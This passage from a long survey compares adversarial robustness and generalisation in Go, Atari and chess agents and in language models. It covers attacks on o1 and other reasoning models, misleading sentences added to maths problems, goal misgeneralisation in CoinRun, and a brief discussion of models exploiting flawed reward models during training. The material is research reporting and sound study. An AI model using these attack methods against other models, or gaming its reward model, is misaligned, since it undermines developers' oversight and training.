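But the Go test was also harder. The prompt told o1 which passage to distrust, whereas KataGo had no warning about rings. Many of the attacks on o1 were also weaker than the Go adversary, which had trained for thousands of GPU-days. The researchers tried one very powerful attack, which replaces words with arbitrary vectors optimised directly against the network. Ordinary users can't do this. With enough vectors of unlimited size, the attack almost always succeeded, although more reasoning still helped on nearly all tasks.

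Extra reasoning did not help when the rules were unclear. When a request might or might not break a content policy, attackers could often find a wording that the policy didn't clearly forbid. Go doesn't have this problem because its rules determine who has won.

Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases, except at the lowest reasoning setting. Zaremba and colleagues think the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, though a confusing input could also cause both the long reasoning and the mistake. Zhou and Riis's Nim program similarly spent almost all of four million simulations on losing moves. Attackers could also get o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to attack. This worked less well on o1-preview.

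*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning also protects smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when attackers had access to the intermediate steps, longer reasoning made the models less robust, presumably because it gave attackers more to exploit.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. Models already trained on attacks should therefore gain the most, and the paper's experiments support this. One Go result also fits. A moderate amount of search nearly stopped the atari attack on the adversarially trained KataGo, although search helped much less against the last adversary of the series.

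### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Attacks on mathematical reasoning can use ordinary text instead of optimised nonsense. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems, into templates. They then generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did better on the original problems than on the new versions, perhaps because the originals had leaked into the models' training data. The difference was negligible for GPT-4o.

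Scores also varied between the 50 sets of 100 problems, by more than 12 percentage points for the model Gemma2-9B. Chance alone could produce a spread that large. If a model had an independent 80% chance of solving each problem, its scores on 50 such sets would typically range from about 71% to 89%. Still, if a model had fully mastered the method, its accuracy would not depend on which numbers a problem contained.

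Their best-known test added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. For example, a problem about counting apples might mention that some were small. Performance fell by up to 65%, and showing the models examples with similar irrelevant information did not fix this. The researchers infer that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically. They also suggest a simpler cause. The training problems may have contained only necessary information, so a model could have learned to use every number it sees.

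### Cats and three problems in 200

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues looked for sentences that would mislead a model when added to any mathematics problem. They used GPT-4o to write the additions and tested them on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model than the reasoning models they wanted to attack. The additions caused V3 to answer incorrectly on 574 of the 1,618 problems it had originally solved. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 also answered about 114 of these altered problems incorrectly.

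People then checked the successful attacks on R1. Only 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning, although GPT-4o was told not to change it. Of the problems that kept their meaning, R1 answered about 80% incorrectly. Such checks matter for any automatic attack, because a different answer isn't a mistake if the question has changed.

From the remaining cases, the researchers chose three additions that didn't depend on the problem:

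- advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings
- the "interesting fact" that cats sleep for most of their lives
- the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

They tested these additions on 225 problems with R1 and with a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. The paper reports each addition's effect as a multiple of the normal error rate. The table converts these multiples into percentages, assuming that the paper numbers the additions in the order above.

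| Addition | R1 errors | Smaller model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Savings advice | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| Cats | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Suggested answer | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Wrong with at least one of the three | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Wrong at least once in three tries, if additions had no effect | 4.4% | 8.2% |

The paper's headline claim of a 300% increase comes from the fifth row, but a rise from 1.5% to 4.5% is a 200% increase, and the attacker gets three chances to cause a mistake. The last row is a calculation of how often three chances would produce a mistake by luck, if the normal rate refers to a single attempt and mistakes are independent. Real mistakes probably cluster on hard problems, so luck alone would produce fewer failures than this. Even so, the combined figure is a poor measure of the effect of one irrelevant sentence.

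The individual results are weaker than the paper's headline claim. The savings advice and the suggested answer raised R1's errors by the equivalent of two to four problems in 225. The sentence about cats had no measured effect on R1 and only a small one on the other model, although the abstract says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

The suggested answer isn't really irrelevant either, since a student might also trust a hint from the person who set the problem. On one geometry problem, R1 originally found the correct length, 61, in 2,346 tokens. With the suggestion added, it used 16,420 tokens. It made a mistake, identified the resulting contradiction, and eventually answered 175 because the problem had hinted at it. The failure is therefore partly misplaced trust. Answers were often longer even when they were correct. With an addition, R1's answer was more than twice its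 original length in 16.2% of cases, and o1's in 9.9%.

### Newer tests

Later work confirms that distractors still cause mistakes, but much of it uses small or old models. *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant information to mathematics problems in Bengali. On one set of problems, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5, a small model with three billion weights, fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Reasoning models did much better, but still lost 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points and used about five times as many tokens as standard models. The most harmful distractors were numbers belonging to other people or things in the story.

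Model size has a mixed effect here too. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) tested the older Llama-2 family on problems with irrelevant numbers. Larger models were better at ignoring the extra numbers on complex problems, but performance on simple ones did not improve steadily with size. *MSCR* (2025) reports that changing a single word lowers accuracy in nearly all of the twelve models it tested. That result depends on how well the researchers excluded changes that altered the question.

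The most relevant test of newer models uses misleading hints, which are harder to handle than irrelevant facts. *Seirênes* (2026) describes an adversary, built on a model with only four billion weights, that writes hints that start with a valid step and then add a false one. In geometry, for example, a hint might go from two equal areas to the false claim that the whole figure is symmetrical. The hints also misled GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, although the adversary had trained against a weaker model. KataGo's adversary likewise beat a program much stronger than itself, and its attack partly transferred to other programs. However, a plausible false proof could also mislead a good student, so this is weaker evidence that models make mistakes a beginner would avoid.

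### How far the comparison with Go holds

Language models respond to repair much as KataGo does. Training against a known attack works well, but a variation that people find trivial can get around the defense. Scale helps unevenly in both cases. Howe and colleagues' finding about the position of the added tokens is the closest parallel to the new kinds of ring, because the models had learned to resist the attack only in roughly the form they had seen.

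The evidence for a shared cause is weaker. A lack of relevant training examples could explain both KataGo's mistakes with rings of stones and language models' errors on GSM-Symbolic problems with irrelevant clauses. It is less clear that this explains why ten particular tokens change a spam filter's decision when other equally unfamiliar tokens do not.

A Go program also has a narrower task. Its goal is always to win, and its opponent can only make legal moves on a board of fixed size. A language model accepts almost any text, and it must tell apart the instructions, false claims and irrelevant facts that the text may contain. Attackers therefore have far more options, and it is hard to train a model against all of them. But a developer can tell a language model which text to distrust, and the model can apply that warning to attacks it has never seen.

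KataGo's failure is in some ways more surprising than a classifier's, because Go is a narrow task, which should have made it easier to cover every case. KataGo also has many moves in which to save its ring of stones, while a classifier chooses a label only once.

### Weaknesses during training

Poor robustness may matter less when the "attacker" is another model being trained. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would judge an answer. Training then rewards the language model for answers that the reward model overrates, much as KataGo's adversary searched for positions that KataGo misjudged.

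Some researchers think this mainly makes training less efficient. Developers can keep collecting human judgements and use them to correct the reward model whenever the language model's outputs expose a flaw in it. They can also penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. A less robust reward model would then require more human judgements, but training could still succeed.

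Others reply that the number of judgements needed could grow very quickly on some tasks. The remedy also depends on people recognising bad answers, which they may be unable to do when the answers are too complex. Developers could train a reward model to output "I don't know" in such cases and use another method of supervision for them. The model would still have to detect misleading answers, which may be easier than judging them correctly but is also an unsolved problem.

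## Changed versions of familiar games: Atari agents and language models

Researchers found the cyclic attack on KataGo and the misleading sentences in mathematics problems by deliberately searching for weaknesses. Programs that play Atari games can fail without such a search. A program that has mastered a game may play far worse after researchers change a small part of the game, even if the change makes it easier.

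### Learning a game from pixels and score

Pong, Breakout and other games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, became a standard test for reinforcement learning with deep neural networks. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced a network that learned to play directly from the raw pixels on the screen. Researchers call such a program an agent, and this one became known as DQN, short for Deep Q-Network.

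A 2015 version learned 49 games. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it had no game-specific features and received only the pixels and the score. The network takes four consecutive frames, which show movement, and passes them through three convolutional layers and one ordinary layer. For each joystick action a, it outputs Q(s,a), an estimate of the points the agent will collect from screen s onwards if it takes that action and then plays well. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate and doesn't search ahead.

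Training makes this quantity small:

(r + γ · max Q⁻(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))²

Here r is the number of points the action has just earned, s′ is the next screen, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The constant γ is slightly below 1, so later points count for less. Q⁻ is a frozen copy of the network. The program updates this copy only periodically, so that the target doesn't shift at every step. If γ is 0.99, an action earns one point and the frozen copy's highest estimate for a next action is 4, the target is 4.96. If the network's own estimate was 4.5, training raises it.

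Nothing in this formula refers to a paddle or a ball, so an agent can learn to use any pattern of pixels that predicts points, even if the pattern does so only by coincidence. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which agents used the opponent's paddle to decide where to move, and did worse once researchers hid the opponent or changed its behaviour.

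Such a cue is called a shortcut, and it is hard to spot. Importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice, highlight the ball and both paddles in Pong, so a viewer would naturally conclude that the agent follows the ball. Researchers can find out which of the two cues the agent uses only by breaking the link between them.

As with AlphaZero, each Atari game needed its own trained network. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one game couldn't play another well.

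### Breakout with the paddle moved

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, tested smaller changes using the game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They trained agents on the standard game with A3C, a successor to DQN, and tested them on changed versions without further training. They compared A3C with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect about objects and plans with them. The table shows average scores.

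| Version of Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Not reported | Not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Group of bricks that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

Raising the paddle doesn't change how the ball bounces or how points are scored, so a system that had learned those rules could play on as before, as the Schema Network did. The middle column shows results for agents that received extra input marking the shapes of objects and the parts of the paddle. They still did badly, so their problem wasn't only a failure to pick out objects in the image.

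The comparison is weaker evidence against A3C than it seems, because its agents trained on 200,000 frames, whereas 200 million is common for Atari. They may have played standard Breakout poorly too, and without a score on it, nobody can calculate how much the changes lowered their performance. Kansky and colleagues also assert that people adapt to these versions easily, but they didn't test any people.

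### Easier games and lower scores

Blüml and colleagues avoided most of these problems. They used well-trained agents, reported scores on the original games and recruited human players. They mainly chose changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, because a drop in score on a harder game might only show that the game is harder. The games' source code isn't public, so they changed the values in the console's memory while the games ran.

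The agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames, and their weights stayed fixed during the tests. The table shows scores for DQN, PPO and IMPALA before and after eight of the changes. PPO is a widely used method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
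| Boxing: agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all bricks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
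| Star Gunner: flyers stay still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

In Kangaroo, the player guides a mother kangaroo to her joey while monkeys punch her and throw coconuts. When both dangers were removed, she could walk there safely, but the agents scored almost nothing. The Pong result is what one would expect from agents using the shortcut, because the ball moves as before but the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is.

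About 130 people took part in the human comparison, each on one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the changed version for 15. People scored higher on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. The exceptions were Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chase the player, and Ms. Pac-Man, where it altered the maze. IMPALA's scores fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games, and the other methods did even worse.

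This is strong evidence that the agents lacked something the human players had, though the comparison somewhat favors the humans. They always played the changed version last, after up to half an hour of practice, and could keep learning as they played, while the agents couldn't learn during the test. Practice might explain a modest human improvement, but it hardly explains why an agent falls from 13,525 points to zero. The kangaroo can no longer earn points by punching monkeys, but that is also a poor explanation for the drop, because people lost those points too and still improved.

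Blüml and colleagues go too far when they write that agents "systematically" fail on simpler versions. Turning the bricks red had little effect on DQN and PPO, and two of the three agents in the table multiplied their scores in Star Gunner. IMPALA's average over all the changed versions stayed above that of expert human players. Scores seem to collapse only when a change affects something the agent happened to rely on.

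They also tested agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. Colour changes barely affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops. Agents built from decision trees, which choose actions through a series of simple questions about the objects, did best and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Better perception therefore fixes the failures with colour, but failures like the one in Pong also depend on which relation between objects the agent has learned to use.

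### More levels, better play on unseen ones

An Atari agent has little need to learn anything general, because it plays nearly the same scenes millions of times. Many researchers think varied training would fix this, and the best evidence from games for this view comes from CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced this simple platform game, in which a program can generate as many levels as researchers want. The character starts at the far left, and the agent is rewarded only for getting past the obstacles to a coin at the far right.

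They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, each for the same number of steps, then tested them on levels they had never played. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five repetitions. The smaller network uses the design of the 2015 Atari network, and the larger one uses IMPALA's.

| Training levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels | Smaller network, new levels |
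|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 66.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 70.5 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 72.5 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 75.6 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 78.4 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 84.0 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 87.6 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 90.0 |

After training on 100 levels, the larger network solved almost all of them but failed on a third of new levels. After training on 16,000, it failed on only 2.2% of new levels. The two networks did equally well on new levels when trained on 100, so the larger one's advantage appeared only with more varied training.

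How much variety an agent needs depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 87.5% of new levels, and agents trained on 128,000 solved 99.1%. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels but 2.2 on new ones.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the method to a collection of 16 games called Procgen. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they played new levels as well as familiar ones. Larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels, while the small network design used for Atari almost completely failed to train.

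One of their experiments imitates the usual Atari set-up. Agents always played the levels in the same order and had to start again from the first level after a mistake. They became competent at the first several levels of most games. But when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general. The same training method can therefore produce a narrow or a fairly general player, depending on the levels used in training.

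In all these tests, however, the same generator produced both the training levels and the new ones. The results show that an agent can learn to handle more of the same kind of variety, which is a less demanding test than the one Blüml and colleagues gave their agents.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a far broader attempt by DeepMind. Its Adaptive Agent trained in XLand 2.0, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and the games played in them. The tasks also differ in the rules for how objects change, and some require experiments, tools or dividing labour with other players. The agent may get several trials at a task. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory, so it can use what it learns in one trial in the next. The Atari agents in Blüml and colleagues' tests had no such chance to adapt.

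DeepMind both trained and tested the Adaptive Agent in XLand 2.0, a vast set of tasks that somebody designed. Its success there doesn't show that it could adapt to Breakout or any other game built differently.

### Lost skill and wrong goals

An agent that scores badly on a changed game may have lost the ability to do anything useful there, or it may be competently pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the second failure goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin elsewhere. The agent avoided enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

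In training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same rewards, so the agent had no incentive to learn the goal its designers intended. Going right was probably also easier to learn. Cobbe and colleagues had also put the coin at the far right of every level, both in training and in the new levels. Their success rates of up to 98% therefore show that agents learned to cross unfamiliar levels, but an agent that ignored the coin could have scored just as well.

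Langosco and colleagues define the idea in terms of an agent's trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions it goes through. They compare two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The first formula gives the probability that something pursuing a goal would behave this way, averaged over possible goals R. The second gives the same probability for devices d, which follow fixed patterns without pursuing anything. The weights η are how plausible each goal or device is beforehand. If the agent earns little reward on the changed task, but its trajectories are on average more probable under the first formula than under the second, it has misgeneralised its goal. The researchers calculated these probabilities only in a simple grid world. In CoinRun, they proposed a likely goal and ran further tests, which favoured "move right" over "move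 to the wall".

How often the agent gets the coin is not enough to identify the failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the agent, trained on 100,000 levels, still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. The coin was often on the way to the right, and when it wasn't, the trained agent ran past it.

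When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. In another repeat of the experiment, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. A hundred thousand levels without such variation had not taught the agent to do this. The number of levels matters less than whether they vary the feature that separates the intended goal from the accidental one.

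Designers may not know in advance which feature that is, and other cases are harder to fix. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear in a larger area around the corner, the agent still used the corner as a guide until that area was quite large. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is clearly a mistake, because the training hadn't established whether colour or shape mattered.

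The distinction also helps explain the Atari results. The Boxing agent probably lost its skill, because a boxer of a new colour no longer matched what the network had learned to control. The Kangaroo agent seems more likely to have learned the wrong goal. Blüml and colleagues observe that agents in that game favour punching enemies over reaching the joey, and such an agent would have little to do once the enemies were gone. Either failure could produce a score of zero, so researchers would have to watch the agents play the changed game to be sure.

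### Familiar tasks with one assumption changed

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) applied a version of this test to language models, comparing their performance on ordinary and counterfactual versions of the same tasks. A counterfactual task keeps a familiar method but changes an assumption behind it, such as adding in base nine, where 5 + 6 is written 12. The paper used 11 counterfactual tasks and tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023).

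The models did substantially worse on the changed versions, whether or not they wrote out a chain of thought. GPT-4 usually passed a separate check of whether it understood the changed condition, but it still failed to apply that condition consistently. In most cases, however, the models did better than chance, so they had learned part of the method as well as the familiar answers.

These models predate reasoning models, and their results are a poor guide to current systems. The frontier models that Rada and Lisý tested, for instance, played disguised Nim and tic-tac-toe almost as well as the original games.

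### Simulating a game from its rules

In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (February 2026), Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk gave models the harder task of working out exactly what happens in a game. The 35 games were written in the Game Description Language, a formal language for stating rules. In this language, a position is a list of facts, such as which piece stands on which square. Rules determine which moves are legal and which facts hold after a move. Any fact that no rule produces is false in the next position, even if it was true before.

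They gave each model the complete rules and four tasks. An ordinary program can apply such rules exactly, so the researchers knew every correct answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that were right in every detail, averaged over the 35 games.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the position after one move | 95.6 | 83.6 | 80.6 | 31.3 |
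| List all legal moves | 83.9 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 14.1 |
| Give the position after five moves | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Choose five legal moves and give the final position | 65.3 | 46.9 | 34.7 | 9.6 |

This standard is severe because one wrong fact makes the whole answer wrong. The researchers also measured the overlap between the model's list of facts and the correct list, dividing the number of facts in both lists by the number in at least one. A model that gives nine of the ten correct facts and adds a false one scores 9/11, or 82%. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists of legal moves had an average overlap of 78.3%, but only 15% of the lists were complete and correct.

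Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, steadily for the Gemini models and more erratically for the others. Accumulated mistakes explain much of the fall. If a model handled each move correctly 95.6% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would complete five moves correctly 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.4%, but it also had to derive the starting position from the rules, whereas the one-move task supplied that position.

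Some failures had nothing to do with the game. On battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right position after five moves in only 30% of cases. The paper's more convincing explanation is that the model identified the relevant facts but kept misplacing brackets. The paper also attributes the failures to the game's complex interactions, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash got every case right.

### The same rules with different names

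Świechowski and colleagues then replaced the names in the rules but kept the structure. They used numbered placeholders such as "term1", random strings of letters and digits, or unrelated dictionary words such as "chair" and "forest". The table shows exact answers after five moves.

| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
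| Random strings | 64.3 | 41.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Placeholders | 58.3 | 42.7 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Dictionary words | 52.3 | 31.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

The researchers call the decline mild. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro when measured by overlap, which was 86.5% with the original names and between 82.2% and 89.8% with the others. But it understates the decline for GPT-OSS, which lost about four fifths of its exact answers in the best case and nearly all of them in the worst.

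The effect also grew with the length of the task. Replacing the original names with placeholders lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8.9 percentage points after one move and by 18.1 points after ten. Meaningful names seem to help a model keep track of many facts at once, much as they help a programmer. Placeholders look alike and are easy to mix up, which may be why random strings lowered the strongest model's accuracy less.

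Dictionary words did the most damage by this measure, and the researchers suspect that their everyday meanings interfere with the rules. Two of the mistakes they found with the original names support this. In a game called farmers, the rules omit, apparently by accident, that players lose the goods they hold when they acquire a different kind. The Gemini models applied the missing rule anyway. In two versions of checkers, the rules drop all facts about the white squares after the first move, but the models often kept them. Both answers are sensible guesses about how such a game ought to work, but wrong under the rules as written.

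### Comparing the drops

The Atari agents and the weaker language models lost similar shares of their performance. IMPALA lost more than half its score on most of the games that people also played, and GPT-OSS lost 79 to 96% of its exact answers, depending on the new names. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 12 to 29%. These percentages measure different things, because a single misplaced fact counts as a complete failure in the rule-simulation test, while an Atari agent can make many mistakes and still collect points.

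The more important difference is that Świechowski and colleagues tested no people. In the Atari work, people found most of the changed games easier, so the agents failed where a beginner would have improved. A person tracking a chess position described in random strings would surely make more mistakes than usual, so some decline under those conditions doesn't show a weakness peculiar to machines. The farmers error comes closer to showing one, but a person who skimmed the rules could easily make it too.

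The causes of their mistakes also differ. An Atari agent in a changed game isn't told the rules and can only apply the cues that worked in training. A language model in the rule-simulation test is given every rule. Its mistakes come partly from having to keep track of the game over many steps and partly from expectations learned elsewhere, which an agent trained on a single game doesn't have. Both can still rely on associations that usually hold. An Atari agent may associate a paddle with a ball, and a language model may associate the word "checkers" with a board whose squares don't disappear.

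The repairs therefore differ. Developers have to identify the feature that misleads an Atari agent, then retrain the agent on games that vary it. Users of a language model can give the symbols clearer names, have the model check each position before it continues, or pass the rules to an ordinary program that applies them exactly. Świechowski and colleagues recommend such checks wherever a mistake would be serious.

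## Chess: one game learned by specialised networks and by language models

Atari agents and language models differ in design, size and training, so it is hard to tell which difference accounts for their different mistakes. Chess allows a closer comparison because transformers have learned it in several ways. Some learned only chess, either from an engine's scores or from written records of games. Language models, which are also transformers, learned it along with everything else in their training text.

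### Learning from Stockfish's scores

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues asked how well a network could play chess without searching ahead. They extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess, and used the engine Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in each position, at 50 milliseconds per move. The 15.3 billion scores would have taken about 24 years to compute if the researchers had not run the engine in parallel.

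Stockfish states an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted an advantage of c centipawns into a chance of winning:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · c))

A player who is one pawn ahead has a 59% chance of winning, and one who is five pawns ahead has an 86% chance. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into 128 equal ranges and trained a transformer to predict the range for each move. Their largest network has 270 million weights in 16 layers, which is very small for a language model. To play, the program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected chance of winning, without looking at the opponent's possible replies.

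The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data. The table compares it with other programs.

| Program | What the network learned from | Search | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million weights | Stockfish's scores | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
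| Transformer, 9 million weights | Stockfish's scores | None | 2025 | 88.9% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | Self-play | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | Self-play | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, complete | Self-play | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network | Self-play | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, complete | Self-play | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
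| Stockfish 16, as used for the scores | Older Stockfish's estimates | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Text | None | 1755 | 66.5% |

The ratings come from a tournament between the programs, except the last, which comes from games against other programs on Lichess. Elo ratings predict the share of points a player will score, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

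By this formula, the largest transformer should score about 9% against the version of Stockfish that taught it.

The transformer design doesn't seem to determine how well a network plays. Without search, Leela's convolutional value network is somewhat stronger than the largest transformer. AlphaZero's value network, which has 27.6 million weights, is about as strong as a transformer a third of its size. These programs also differ in their data and inputs, so Ruoss and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from comparing them.

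Ruoss and colleagues trained small versions of their network, all with the same design, on three different tasks, and the choice of task made a clear difference. The version that learned to score moves solved 83.3% of 1,000 puzzles, the version that learned to score positions solved 77.5%, and the version that learned only to imitate Stockfish's top move solved 65.7%. Most of the gap seems to come from the amount of data, because each position supplies about 29 scored moves but only one top move.

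### Won positions that the network fails to win

The strongest transformer sees only the current position, so it can't tell when a move would repeat a position for the third time and make the game a draw. An added rule assigns a 50% chance of winning to any move that completes a repetition, but the program still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into one.

It can also fail to finish a game it has almost won. During training, every forced checkmate counted as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or 20. Several moves may therefore receive the same top score, and the program may keep switching between winning plans without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues solved this by using Stockfish, so the program's ability to finish won games partly depends on an engine that searches. If the network gives each of its five best moves a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation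 confirms this, the program plays the one Stockfish rates highest.

These failures come from the missing history and the way the researchers labelled the data, and neither is a general limit of transformers. A third weakness, the network's much lower rating against other programs (2299) than against people (2895), is harder to explain. People often resign lost positions, which spares the network from finishing the game, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. But a chess master who examined the games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than people do. The researchers acknowledge that opponents might find weaknesses through repeated play. Nobody trained an adversary against the network as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, so its high rating is weak evidence of how well it would play in the worst case.

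### The language model that continued chess games

The first language model to attract wide attention for its chess was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in 2023. Users gave it the moves of a game in chess notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and let it continue the text. Ruoss and colleagues used the same method because the model invented fewer moves when it had a complete record of the game. It solved more puzzles than AlphaZero's policy network did, even though nobody had built it to play chess.

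GPT-4 was more capable at most tasks, but early tests found that it struggled to complete a game without an illegal move. A likely reason is that it was given chat prompts. Game records are common in training data, whereas conversations about a chess position are much rarer. OpenAI researchers Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) disclosed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that GPT-4's pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher. GPT-4 was therefore trained on good chess, but a chat prompt may not have brought out what it had learned.

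A model trained to predict text also isn't rewarded for winning. If a game record begins with poor moves, the most likely continuation contains more poor moves. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Adam Karvonen (2024) found signs of this in a small transformer he trained on millions of Lichess game records. The model's internal activity encoded an estimate of the players' skill, and pushing this estimate upwards raised its win rate by a factor of up to 2.6. Self-play programs shouldn't have this problem, since their training rewards only the result.

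### Playing against random moves

Chat models and reasoning models usually play through a harness, which can affect the result as much as the model does. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) gave models three actions: view the board, list the legal moves, or make a move. The models received no record of earlier moves. A model lost if it used ten turns of conversation without moving or failed three times in a row to choose a valid action. Each model played 30 games as Black against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. A game was declared a draw if it was still going after 100 moves by each side.

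| Model | Won | Drew | Lost by breaking instructions | Lost by checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o3, low effort | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.3% | 16.7% | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 90% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Average of reasoning models | 45.4% | 30.2% | 24.4% | 0% |
| Average of other models | 0.7% | 24.6% | 71.9% | 2.8% |

The table counts illegal moves and replies in the wrong form together as breaking instructions, so it gives only an upper limit on losses from illegal moves. Models could get a list of legal moves on request, so many of these losses are hard to attribute to ignorance of the rules.

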